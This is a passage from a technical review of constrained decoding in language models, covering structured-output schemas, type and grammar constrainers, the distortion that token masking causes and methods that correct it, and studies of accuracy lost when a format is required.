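In *OMNISTRUCT*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a guaranteed format also improves the content. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o tasks such as finding names in a text, filling in tables and scheduling meetings, and asked for the answers in JSON. The tasks came from 15 datasets, and they ran every task with and without OpenAI's Structured Outputs.

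The constraint had almost no format errors to correct. Unconstrained GPT-4o usually made none, and even for the smaller models in the study, fewer than 0.5% of outputs were unreadable or lacked a required field. With Structured Outputs, GPT-4o's score rose on five datasets and fell on ten. The changes were two points or less except in function calling, where accuracy fell from 84.3% to 81.0%. In the meeting task, GPT-4o was right 32.4% of the time without the constraint and 30.4% with it, so about two-thirds of its schedules were readable but wrong.

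Most of these schemas were small, whereas JSONSchemaBench tested a much weaker model on schemas with hundreds of fields, which explains some of the difference in results. A constraint can improve the output only where the model would otherwise break the format.

A schema can also cause errors. Suppose a company uses the schema with one true-or-false field named "paid" to process customer emails, and one email does not mention payment. The model might give a probability of 0.90 to `null`, JSON's way of marking a missing value, 0.06 to `true` and 0.04 to `false`. The mask blocks `null` because the schema permits only `true` and `false`, and rescaling raises `true` to 0.6 and `false` to 0.4. The company's software then receives a definite answer, with no sign that it was a guess.

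OpenAI warns that the model always tries to follow the schema and may make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema. The company recommends explaining in the prompt what to return in such cases. The schema must then allow that answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a weather tool has a required field for the temperature unit, which can be F or C. A second version also allows `null`, so the model can leave the unit open if the user did not give one, though it may still guess.

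### Types reduce compilation errors

Programs have to meet stricter rules than most data. Mündler and colleagues examined TypeScript programs that six open-weight models wrote without a constraint, and found that 6% of the compilation errors were grammar errors and 94% were type errors. Because a constraint on grammar alone could prevent few of these compilation errors, they tested their type constraint on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and of MBPP, another collection of short programming tasks.

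When the models wrote programs from a description, the type constraint reduced the number that failed to compile by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. A perfect grammar constraint would have reduced it by 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed all their tests rose by an average of only 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. The relative increase was larger, at 37%, when the models repaired programs that did not compile, a task they often failed without a constraint.

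In one example, DeepSeek Coder 33B had to write a TypeScript function that finds the largest divisor of a number other than the number itself. It wrote a loop that counts down and returns the first divisor it finds. For some inputs, such as negative numbers, the loop returns nothing, which breaks TypeScript's rules for this function. The constrainer did not allow the function to end there, so the model added `return 1`, which completed the function correctly.

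The constraint increased the median time per program by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Some programs were left unfinished. For example, CodeLlama 34B began to call `sort` on a number, which TypeScript does not allow. The constrainer blocked this, and the model used `toString` instead, then kept adding text operations to the same expression until it ran out of time or tokens.

Mündler and colleagues' comparison favoured the constraint. Their constrainer supports only part of TypeScript, and they wanted to estimate the effect of one that supports all of it. They therefore kept every unconstrained program that compiled, and generated a new one under the constraint only when the first failed to compile. The constraint could never spoil a program that already worked, and some of the gain may have come from having a second attempt. The results support using the constraint after a failed compilation,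 but they do not show what happens when it is always on.

### When a constrainer blocks good programs

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the same constrainer on the same six models, but applied it to every program from the start. They ran each HumanEval problem ten times at each of three temperatures, and stopped generating a program after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. The table gives the results at temperature 0.1.

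| Model | Correct, constrained | Correct, unconstrained | Compiled, constrained | Compiled, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.0% | 35.7% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.5% | 58.4% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3% | 82.3% | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.0% | 74.8% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 46.5% | 50.3% | 94.9% | 92.6% |

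Every model solved fewer problems with the constraint. Four of the six also produced a smaller share of programs that compiled, although the constraint is meant to prevent compilation errors. Part of the reason is that some constrained programs reached the time or token limit before they were complete. With Qwen2.5 32B, this happened to 3.5% of constrained programs and no unconstrained ones, which can explain at most about a third of the ten-point drop in correct programs. At higher temperatures, the constraint helped weaker models write programs that compile. At temperature 1.0, 92.0% of CodeLlama 34B's programs compiled with the constraint and 85.5% without it, but the model still did not solve more problems with the constraint.

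Biagiola and colleagues trace the losses to incompleteness. TypeScript lets a program call a function that it defines further down, and models often write programs this way. The constrainer accepts only names already declared, so it blocks such calls. In one problem, the model had to count even and odd palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Without a constraint, Gemma 2 2B called `isPalindrome` and defined it afterwards, which is valid. With the constraint, the model could write `is` but not `isPalindrome`, so it completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in test for values that are not numbers. It then defined a function, `isN`, that the program never called. The program had no type errors, but it gave the wrong result. In other cases, the same substitution led the model to repeat itself until it reached the limit.

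The constrainer can also reject good programs. Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 compiling programs without a constraint, and 982 of them (23%) failed the constrainer's check. Before adopting a constrainer, developers can run the same test on unconstrained outputs they know to be valid.

The probabilities are evidence for the same cause. At temperature 0.1, the model assigned significantly lower probability to its constrained programs than to its unconstrained ones in 22% of tasks, and significantly higher probability in only 2%. In an analysis of Gemma 2 2B, the difference disappeared in tasks that the model solved both with and without constraints.

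One remedy is to train the model to avoid what the constrainer blocks. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded two models for every program that passed the constrainer's check. On HumanEval, the constrained score of Qwen2.5 32B rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without a constraint. The gap almost closed for Gemma 2 2B, but mainly because its unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%, close to its constrained score of 32.1%. The check covered only types, so a program could earn the reward without solving the problem.

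They recommend making a constrainer sound first, then extending it to cover more of the language, because only a sound constrainer guarantees that finished programs compile. This guarantee is less useful when a compiler can check the program afterwards. In their experiments, a constrainer that was almost sound but incomplete lost more correct programs than it gained.

### Results with a complete grammar

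Biagiola and colleagues tested a complete constrainer on TOML, a configuration file format with a much simpler grammar than TypeScript's. They adapted 100 tasks from a JSON test and ran each ten times. They then deliberately made the constrainer incomplete by forbidding one optional feature at a time. The table shows the share of outputs that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
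|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Comments forbidden | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| All optional spaces forbidden | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Space before `=` forbidden | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar raised Gemma 2 2B's score by a relative 54% and Qwen2.5 32B's by 2.5%. It made no difference to the 80B model, which almost never broke the grammar without a constraint. Gemma, the smallest model, gained the most because about 40% of its unconstrained outputs were invalid. With the constraint, it scored higher than Qwen2.5 32B.

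This constrainer was complete but not sound, because a TOML document must not define the same key twice and the grammar cannot enforce this. Without a constraint, Qwen2.5 32B wrote 102 invalid documents out of 1,000 (10.2%), and 66 of them had conflicting keys. With the complete grammar, 6.6% of its documents were still invalid.

Forbidding comments did no harm, but forbidding a single space could greatly lower a model's score. In TOML, `port = 80` and `port= 80` mean the same thing, but the first is the usual style. When the constrainer blocked the space before the equals sign, the 80B model finished almost none of its documents within the limits of 60 seconds and 512 tokens, and its score fell by 97%. The score fell because the constrainer blocked the model's normal way of writing the data, even though it still allowed every possible set of data to be expressed. This matches the earlier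 finding that unusual spacing lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy in mathematics.

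## Why does blocking tokens change which valid answer comes out?

Even a sound and complete constrainer can make a poor valid answer far more likely than a good one. Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, but not those of whole outputs. It allows any token that can still lead to a valid output, even if the model would almost never write that output.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with PyTorch, a machine learning library. A model has to complete a line of code that calculates the rank of a matrix. Older versions of PyTorch had a function called `matrix_rank`, but in PyTorch 2.0 it is `linalg.matrix_rank`. The constrainer allows every function that exists in version 2.0, including `matrix_power`, which multiplies a matrix by itself.

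| Function | Exists in version 2.0 | Probability without a constraint | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | no | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The mask can't block the token `matrix`, because `matrix_power` also starts with it. After `matrix_`, the model gives `rank` a probability of 99.59%, but the mask blocks it. Rescaling then makes `power` the most likely token, and the program calls a function that does something else.

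### The target distribution

Suppose a program ran the model many times without a constraint and discarded every invalid output. The remaining outputs would follow the target distribution, which is the model's distribution restricted to valid outputs. The target probability of an output w is P(w)/Z if w is valid and 0 otherwise, where P(w) is the model's probability for w and Z is the total probability of all valid outputs.

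Dividing by the same Z preserves the probability ratios between valid outputs. In the PyTorch example, `linalg.matrix_rank` should remain about 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`. With masking, it was only about a third as likely.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through a smaller case adapted from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. The grammar accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. These 17 strings are equally likely under the model, so each has a target probability of 1/17.

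With masking, both digits are allowed at the first step, since each can start a valid string, so the model picks 0 half the time. After that first 0, the mask allows only 0s, so the output is always 00000. That string therefore has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17, and the other sixteen valid strings share the remaining half.

Park and colleagues tested this grammar on Mixtral, an open-weight model, by asking it for a binary string that ends in 1. Without a constraint, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. With masking, only 30% did, because the model often started with 0 and could then write only 00000.

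### Measuring the distortion

The size of the error depends on the feasible mass, which is the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. Masking divides the chosen token's probability by this mass. The probability of a whole output, P(w), is the product of its token probabilities. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) shows that masking therefore divides P(w) by the product of the feasible masses at every step. The table shows a check of this on the five-digit example.

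| | 00000 | Each string that starts with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Feasible mass at each step | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Product of feasible masses | 1/16 | 1 |
| Probability with masking | 1/32 ÷ 1/16 = 1/2 | 1/32 |
| Target probability | 1/17 | 1/17 |

The target distribution divides every valid string's probability by the same number, here 17/32. Masking instead divides each string's probability by the product of the fractions of probability that the mask leaves unblocked at each step. The more of the model's probability the mask blocks on the way to a string, the more it inflates that string's probability.

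Low feasible mass does not distort the choice between valid outputs if it affects them all equally. In the earlier example with `{"paid":true}` and `{"paid":false}`, the model may be very unlikely to start with `{"`, but both outputs start that way, so masking raises both probabilities by the same factor. Masking would change their ratio only if the feasible mass after `true` differed from the feasible mass after `false`.

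Blocking tokens often changes which valid answer comes out because some choices leave fewer valid continuations than others. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) uses the example of three-digit binary strings that must contain exactly one 1. A uniform model should produce 100, 010 and 001 equally often, but masking gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Starting with 1 forces both remaining digits to be 0, and masking does not lower the probability of 100 to account for this.

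Researchers usually measure the total distortion as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Reddy and colleagues show that the divergence of the masked distribution from the unconstrained model equals the sum of log(1/feasible mass) over the steps of an output, averaged over masked outputs. In the five-digit example, with base-2 logarithms, the sum is 4 for 00000 and 0 for the other strings. Since 00000 appears half the time, the average is 2 bits.

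Some of this distortion is unavoidable, because any method that produces only valid outputs must differ from the unconstrained model by at least log(1/Z). In this example, that minimum is log(32/17), or 0.91 bits. The target distribution reaches it, so masking adds 1.09 bits of distortion beyond what the rule requires.

### What an exact correction would need

Park and colleagues derive the exact correction. Before rescaling, the program should multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without constraints after that token, would finish with a valid output. They call this chance the expected future grammaticality. It is 1/16 after a first digit of 0, because the model would have to write four more zeros, and 1 after a first digit of 1. The products, 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, rescale to 1/17 and 16/17, which match the target.

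Masking treats this chance as 1 whenever it is above zero. Calculating it exactly would mean adding up the model's probabilities for every possible continuation, which is impractical for real outputs. The methods below either estimate it or avoid needing it.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to sample from the target is to generate outputs without a constraint until one is valid. This is exact, and in the five-digit example it takes fewer than two attempts on average, but the number of attempts rises quickly with output length. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, consider a model that makes an error at each token with probability p. A valid output of d tokens then takes 1/(1 − p)^d attempts on average. With a 1% error rate, that is about 3 attempts for 100 tokens and 152 for 500.

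Without constraints, a model may rarely produce valid output in an unusual format. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to write scripts that test the database program SQLite. Their grammar required a particular line in each script, and only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs were valid.

### Learning from earlier samples

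Park and colleagues' method, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask blocks. Suppose its first output in the five-digit example is 00000. The mask blocked half the probability at each of the last four steps, so the chance of a valid ending after the first 0 is 1/16. ASAp uses this to adjust the first digit of the next output, giving 0 a probability of 1/17 and 1 a probability of 16/17, which are exactly right.

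One pass is enough here because only one valid string starts with 0. With a real grammar, the program treats every unexplored continuation as valid and lowers its estimates when some turn out to be invalid. Park and colleagues proved that the estimates eventually converge to the true values, but this can take a long time. They drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 tasks, which involved writing short programs and parsing sentences, and on some tasks the divergence barely improved.

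ASAp also has to store what it has learned. When Özgü and colleagues tried it with a full SQL grammar, one sample took about 84 minutes. ASAp works best when a few invalid continuations account for most of the blocked probability. According to Melcer and colleagues, when errors are common everywhere, it becomes about as slow as rejection sampling because it has to find each error separately.

### Revising a valid output

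Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which revises an output repeatedly. The program generates an output with masking, cuts it at a random point and generates a new ending, again with masking. It then accepts or rejects the new version using a formula that compares how likely each version is under the model and how likely masking was to propose it. Every version is valid, and the distribution of outputs approaches the target as the number of revisions grows.

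In the simplest variant, which regenerates the whole output each time, the formula only compares the current and proposed strings' products of feasible masses. If the current string is 00000, with a product of 1/16, the program always accepts a proposed string that starts with 1, whose product is 1. If the current string starts with 1, the program accepts 00000 only one time in 16. The probability of ending with 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one revision, 7% after five and 5.9% after ten, which is almost exactly 1/17.

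With Llama 3.1 8B on Park and colleagues' 15 bit-manipulation tasks, ten revisions of this kind reduced the measured divergence to about a fifth of masking's. With the same number of samples, ASAp did worse than masking. These scores include an unknown constant for each task, so they show which method is closer to the target but not exactly by how much. Each output can require up to ten further generations. In a small test by Özgü and colleagues, Markov chain sampling took between 2.4 and 20 times as long per valid output as their fast correction.

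### Weighting several outputs

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several outputs side by side and gives each a weight. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models, using about as much computation as beam search. At each step, masking divides an output's probability by the feasible mass, which is the total probability of the allowed tokens. The program can undo this bias by multiplying the output's weight by the same feasible masses.

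Suppose a program generates 32 strings in the five-digit example and 16 of them start with 0. Each of those 16 ends with a weight of 1/16, so their total weight is 1, while the other strings have a total weight of 16. The weighted share of 00000 is therefore 1/17. During generation, the program can copy partial outputs with high weights and drop those with low ones to avoid using computation on poor starts. With only a few outputs, the correction is rough, because all of them may have started badly.

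This framework can also account for content. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) separates checks that need little computation, such as a grammar, from checks that need a lot. The program applies the first kind at every token and the second only to the partial outputs it has generated.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that draws and tests one token at a time instead of computing the full mask. It then uses weights to correct the distribution over whole outputs. The method needs more tests when the constrained and unconstrained distributions differ more, so it is faster with stronger models, which break the rule less often. It needed orders of magnitude fewer tests than checking the whole vocabulary.

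### Backing up

Masking goes wrong in the PyTorch example because the program can't take back the token `matrix`. Li and colleagues' AdapTrack lets the program undo earlier choices. When the mask blocks `rank`, the program recalculates the probability of every earlier choice. The probability of `matrix` as the first token falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the program keeps it with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%. Otherwise it backs up and picks another first token, which may lead to `linalg.matrix_rank`. Small changes in probability rarely cause it to back up, so it usually keeps most of its work.

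The table shows the share of correct first answers with greedy decoding. The first two rows cover functions from an old version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. The current version offers these functions only under longer names. The last two rows use a corrected version of Mündler and colleagues' type constrainer.

| Task and model | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
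| Old TensorFlow functions, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% |
| The same functions in real code from GitHub, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval in TypeScript, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP in TypeScript, StarCoder2 7B | 56.7% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

The gain is largest in the first row, where Li and colleagues designed the task to produce this kind of trap. In the last row, AdapTrack recovers only half of what masking lost. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the constrainer, which blocks some good programs, and backing up can't recover those.

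In the first test, AdapTrack ran the model about 60% more often than masking when the names had changed and 20% more when they had not. Backing up by at most eight tokens gave most of the benefit.

Melcer and colleagues' method also backs up after an error, but allows some distortion in exchange for speed. They tested it on a simulated model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability, where only four of the 27 possible strings were valid. Masking had a divergence of 0.177 and needed 1.7 model runs per letter of output. ASAp had a divergence of zero but needed 3.6 runs per letter, while their method had a divergence of 0.052 and needed 2.1.

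They also asked Mistral 7B to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A. Masking led to misspelt words such as "computionl", because the model started words that it could not finish correctly without an A. Their method produced ordinary sentences about "intelligent technology".

### Learning the correction in advance

The methods so far repeat their extra work for every output or every new prompt. Özgü and colleagues do most of this work once for each grammar in their method, SHIM. They generate 1,000 outputs without a constraint, recording the parser and lexer states at each token and whether each finished output is valid. They then train a small statistical model to predict the chance of a valid ending from the two states and the candidate token. Training takes at most five minutes. During generation, the program multiplies each allowed token's probability by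 this prediction and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

They tested SHIM with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for short expressions that manipulate bits. The table shows average divergence from the target and average time per output.

| Method | Divergence | Time per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 s |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 s |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 s |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 s |
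| SHIM, logistic regression on the candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 s |

Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was faster than masking, probably because it avoided choices that lead to long, forced outputs. ASAp did worst, but Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, long before it could converge. SHIM's results were mixed on four database queries, and masking was closest to the target on one of them.

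SHIM needs enough valid examples to learn from. Llama produced valid output only 0.4% of the time with the SQLite scripts, and at that rate 1,000 outputs would contain about four valid ones.

Some older methods also estimate the chance of a valid ending in advance, but they use a simplified copy of the language model, for which they can calculate that chance exactly. Building the copy takes a lot of computation, and most of these methods can't handle rules that need a stack.

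### Training the model under the grammar

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the model itself. During training, the model generates several outputs with masking. The original model scores each output on how likely it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. Training then makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. This training needs no correct answers, and the trained model runs at the normal speed of greedy decoding.

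The experiments used Llama models of three sizes to classify scientific abstracts, find names in text and translate English into glosses, a written notation for sign language. Scores were on average 9.8 points higher than with greedy masking. With the 1B model, the translation score rose from 34.2 to 57.0 BLEU. Each new grammar requires new training.

The trained model has a different distribution from the original, so this is not strictly a correction towards the target distribution. Tuccio and colleagues aim for better answers, which may not be the ones the original model would have given most often.

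### More faithful or more correct?

Sampling from the target distribution makes the output more faithful to the model, but more accurate only if the model favours correct answers among the valid ones. If a model gives a wrong valid answer a probability of 0.3 and the right one 0.1, exact sampling returns the wrong answer three times as often as the right one.

Park and colleagues found that ASAp produced more correct programs than masking on some tasks and fewer on others. On one string-processing task, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs in 2,000 samples, while masking produced only 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. Across the string tasks that both methods could solve, ASAp was correct 73% less often than masking, but it did better on the bit-manipulation tasks. They concluded that ASAp had no strong effect on solving the tasks overall.

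Tuccio and colleagues' experiments with the 1B model support this. One method drew ten outputs and kept the one from which the original model could best reconstruct the input. A second method used the same signal but also used weights to correct the bias from masking. The correction raised the score from 48.8 to 51.1 for finding names and from 43.0 to 44.2 for classification, but lowered it from 34.6 to 30.2 for translation. Training the model only to produce outputs to which the original model assigned high probability lowered its classification score from 38.4 to 28.8.

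Faithful sampling has a clearer benefit when the user needs many varied outputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used language models to write starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on thousands of altered inputs. With 100 inputs from masking, the fuzzer reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code within an hour. With inputs from ASAp it reached 29.9%, and with the best Markov chain variant 33.7%. Among the three Markov chain variants, those closer to the target distribution reached fewer branches, although the differences were small.

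The exact sampling methods cannot help when the required format itself leads the model to a worse answer. If every valid output has to start with `{"answer":`, the model must answer before it has written any reasoning, and the target distribution contains only answers produced that way. Reddy and colleagues let the model write an unconstrained draft first, which changes the distribution. Masking bias probably accounts for only a small part of the format tax, the accuracy a model loses when it must answer in a required format.

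## Does requiring a format make a model reason worse?

A required format can lower accuracy in two ways. The model is prompted to write differently from usual, and the constraint then blocks some of the tokens the model would have chosen. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about which lowers accuracy more, and about whether the strongest models lose any accuracy.

### The first reported losses

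In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five language models three kinds of reasoning problem: GSM8K, joining the last letters of several words, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. The models answered in four ways:

1. in ordinary language
2. in ordinary language, with a second step that converted the answer into a format such as JSON
3. directly in the format, because the prompt asked for it
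4. in JSON mode, a setting that enforces valid JSON

Accuracy was usually highest in ordinary language and lowest in JSON mode. Converting a finished answer cost almost nothing.

Accuracy fell much more when the prompt also prescribed the fields. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K without JSON mode, averaged over several wordings of the prompt.

| Model | Ordinary language | JSON, any fields | JSON, prescribed fields |
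|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Some of these losses probably came from unreadable answers rather than worse reasoning. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on GSM8K were unreadable, as were 23% of Llama's. That can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop, because only 0.1% of its answers were unreadable.

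The order of the fields also mattered. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning. In `{"answer": "ke", "reason": "..."}`, the reasoning comes too late to affect the answer. A schema can avoid this by putting the reasoning field first, if constrained decoding enforces the order.

Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's Structured Outputs, which is stricter than JSON mode. The model still did better with it on all three tasks.

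| Task | Ordinary language | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Structured Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Swapped objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

On classification tasks, models did about as well in JSON mode as in ordinary language, and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode when choosing a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format kept the model to the permitted answers. Geng and colleagues, who built JSONSchemaBench, reported gains of up to 4% from constrained decoding on tasks that included mathematics.

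### When the format leaves no room for reasoning

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why some formats must hurt reasoning. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much step-by-step computation it can do per token. To do a longer computation, it has to write down intermediate results and use them when producing later tokens.

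Suppose a model must say whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another, and the grammar allows only "yes" or "no". The model must answer in a single token. Earlier work proved that circuits of fixed depth can do anything a transformer can do in one such step, which places these single-step computations in a complexity class called TC⁰. The route problem is among the hardest in another class, NL. Unless TC⁰ contains all of NL, which most complexity theorists doubt, no transformer can answer this question in one step for maps of every size. If the grammar also allows reasoning before the answer, a suitable transformer can solve the problem by writing out one step of the computation per token.

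The proof applies to grammars with a finite number of possible answers, so it doesn't cover a schema with a reasoning field of unlimited length. A model that answers immediately without a constraint has the same limit, so masking itself isn't the cause.

Banerjee and colleagues address this by constraining only the part of the output that needs it. They prompt the model to put formulas between the markers `<<` and `>>`, and enforce the grammar only there.

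They tested this method, CRANE, on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems with variables in place of numbers, so the answer is a formula. In one problem, a man hires a vehicle and gets some hours free. With a constraint and no reasoning, the model wrote a valid formula that charged for the free hours. With reasoning and no constraint, it used a function that the format doesn't allow. With CRANE, it wrote a formula that was valid and correct. The table shows accuracy for five of the nine models.

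| Model | Answer only, free | Answer only, constrained | Reasoning, free | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21% | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 42% | 42% | 42% | 45% |
| QwQ 32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

When the models answered without reasoning, adding the constraint did almost no harm, changing accuracy by between −1 and +5 points across all nine models. Most of the disadvantage of ordinary constrained decoding therefore came from the missing reasoning. CRANE also beat free reasoning by 2 to 10 points, partly because it prevented badly formed formulas. It used more tokens than ordinary constrained decoding, for example about 159 per answer instead of 27 with Qwen2.5 Math 7B.

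On FOLIO, a test of translating arguments into formal logic, ordinary constrained decoding beat free reasoning with all three models tested. The grammar used for this test already allowed reasoning in comments. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 32.0% with free reasoning, 39.4% with the constraint throughout and 46.3% with CRANE. Only 57% of its unconstrained translations were valid logic, so there were many format errors for the constraint to prevent.

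*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design, in which the model reasons freely until a trigger switches on the constraint.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Training may also affect how well a model performs when a format is required. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared the two kinds on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a short passage. The constrained version required a JSON object with a single answer field.

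| Model family | Base, free | Base, constrained | Tuned, free | Tuned, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5% | 59.6% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek | 75.9% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 75.4% | 58.1% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0% | 38.0% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Phi-3 | not tested | not tested | 72.8% | 63.2% |

On this test, all six tuned models did worse with the constraint and only two of the five base models did better, although Schall and de Melo conclude that base models often benefit from it. The scoring also somewhat favoured unconstrained answers, because an output counted as correct if it contained the right phrase, and a long sentence is more likely to contain it than a short JSON value.

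Schall and de Melo then added a "thinking" field before the answer, and every model's score fell. Mistral's tuned model dropped from 73.7% to 37.3%, but Llama's only from 72.7% to 70.5%. They suggest that reasoning and following the format at the same time was too difficult for these models. Another possible cause is their 64-token limit on SQuAD answers, which would have cut off some outputs before the answer if it also applied here. Looking up a phrase in a passage also needs little reasoning, so the extra field could help less than it would in mathematics.

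When Schall and de Melo enforced JSON without mentioning it in the prompt, the accuracy of Mistral's base model fell from 71.5% to 4.6%. Comparing constrained decoding with free answers can therefore confuse the effect of the constraint with the effect of an unsuitable prompt.

### Separating the prompt from the constraint

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of constraining the output. For the first, they compared free answers with answers to a prompt that asked for a format. For the second, they compared answers to that prompt with and without the constraint.

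They tested ten models on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, using four output formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each format had a place for reasoning, followed by one for the answer. A correct answer counted even if the output was invalid, so format errors alone could not lower the score.

For the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and adding the constraint lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy changed significantly in 39 of the 72 combinations of these models, the three tasks and the four formats. In 36 of those 39, the prompt alone produced a significant change.

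The next table shows average accuracy with free-form answers and how much it changed when the model had to use a format. These averages cover several versions of each prompt.

| Model | Free answers | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
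| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models lost accuracy, as did GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four commercial models. The three newer commercial models lost no accuracy when the prompt merely asked for a format. Their developers do not publish their training methods, so Lee and colleagues could not tell whether this came from specific training on formats or from greater general ability.

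The large drop for GPT-5.4 nano occurred only when the constraint enforced a format other than JSON. On MATH-500, enforcing XML lowered its accuracy by 59 points, while enforcing JSON raised it by 2. Under the XML constraint, the model often skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same prompt and constraint, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5% and the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

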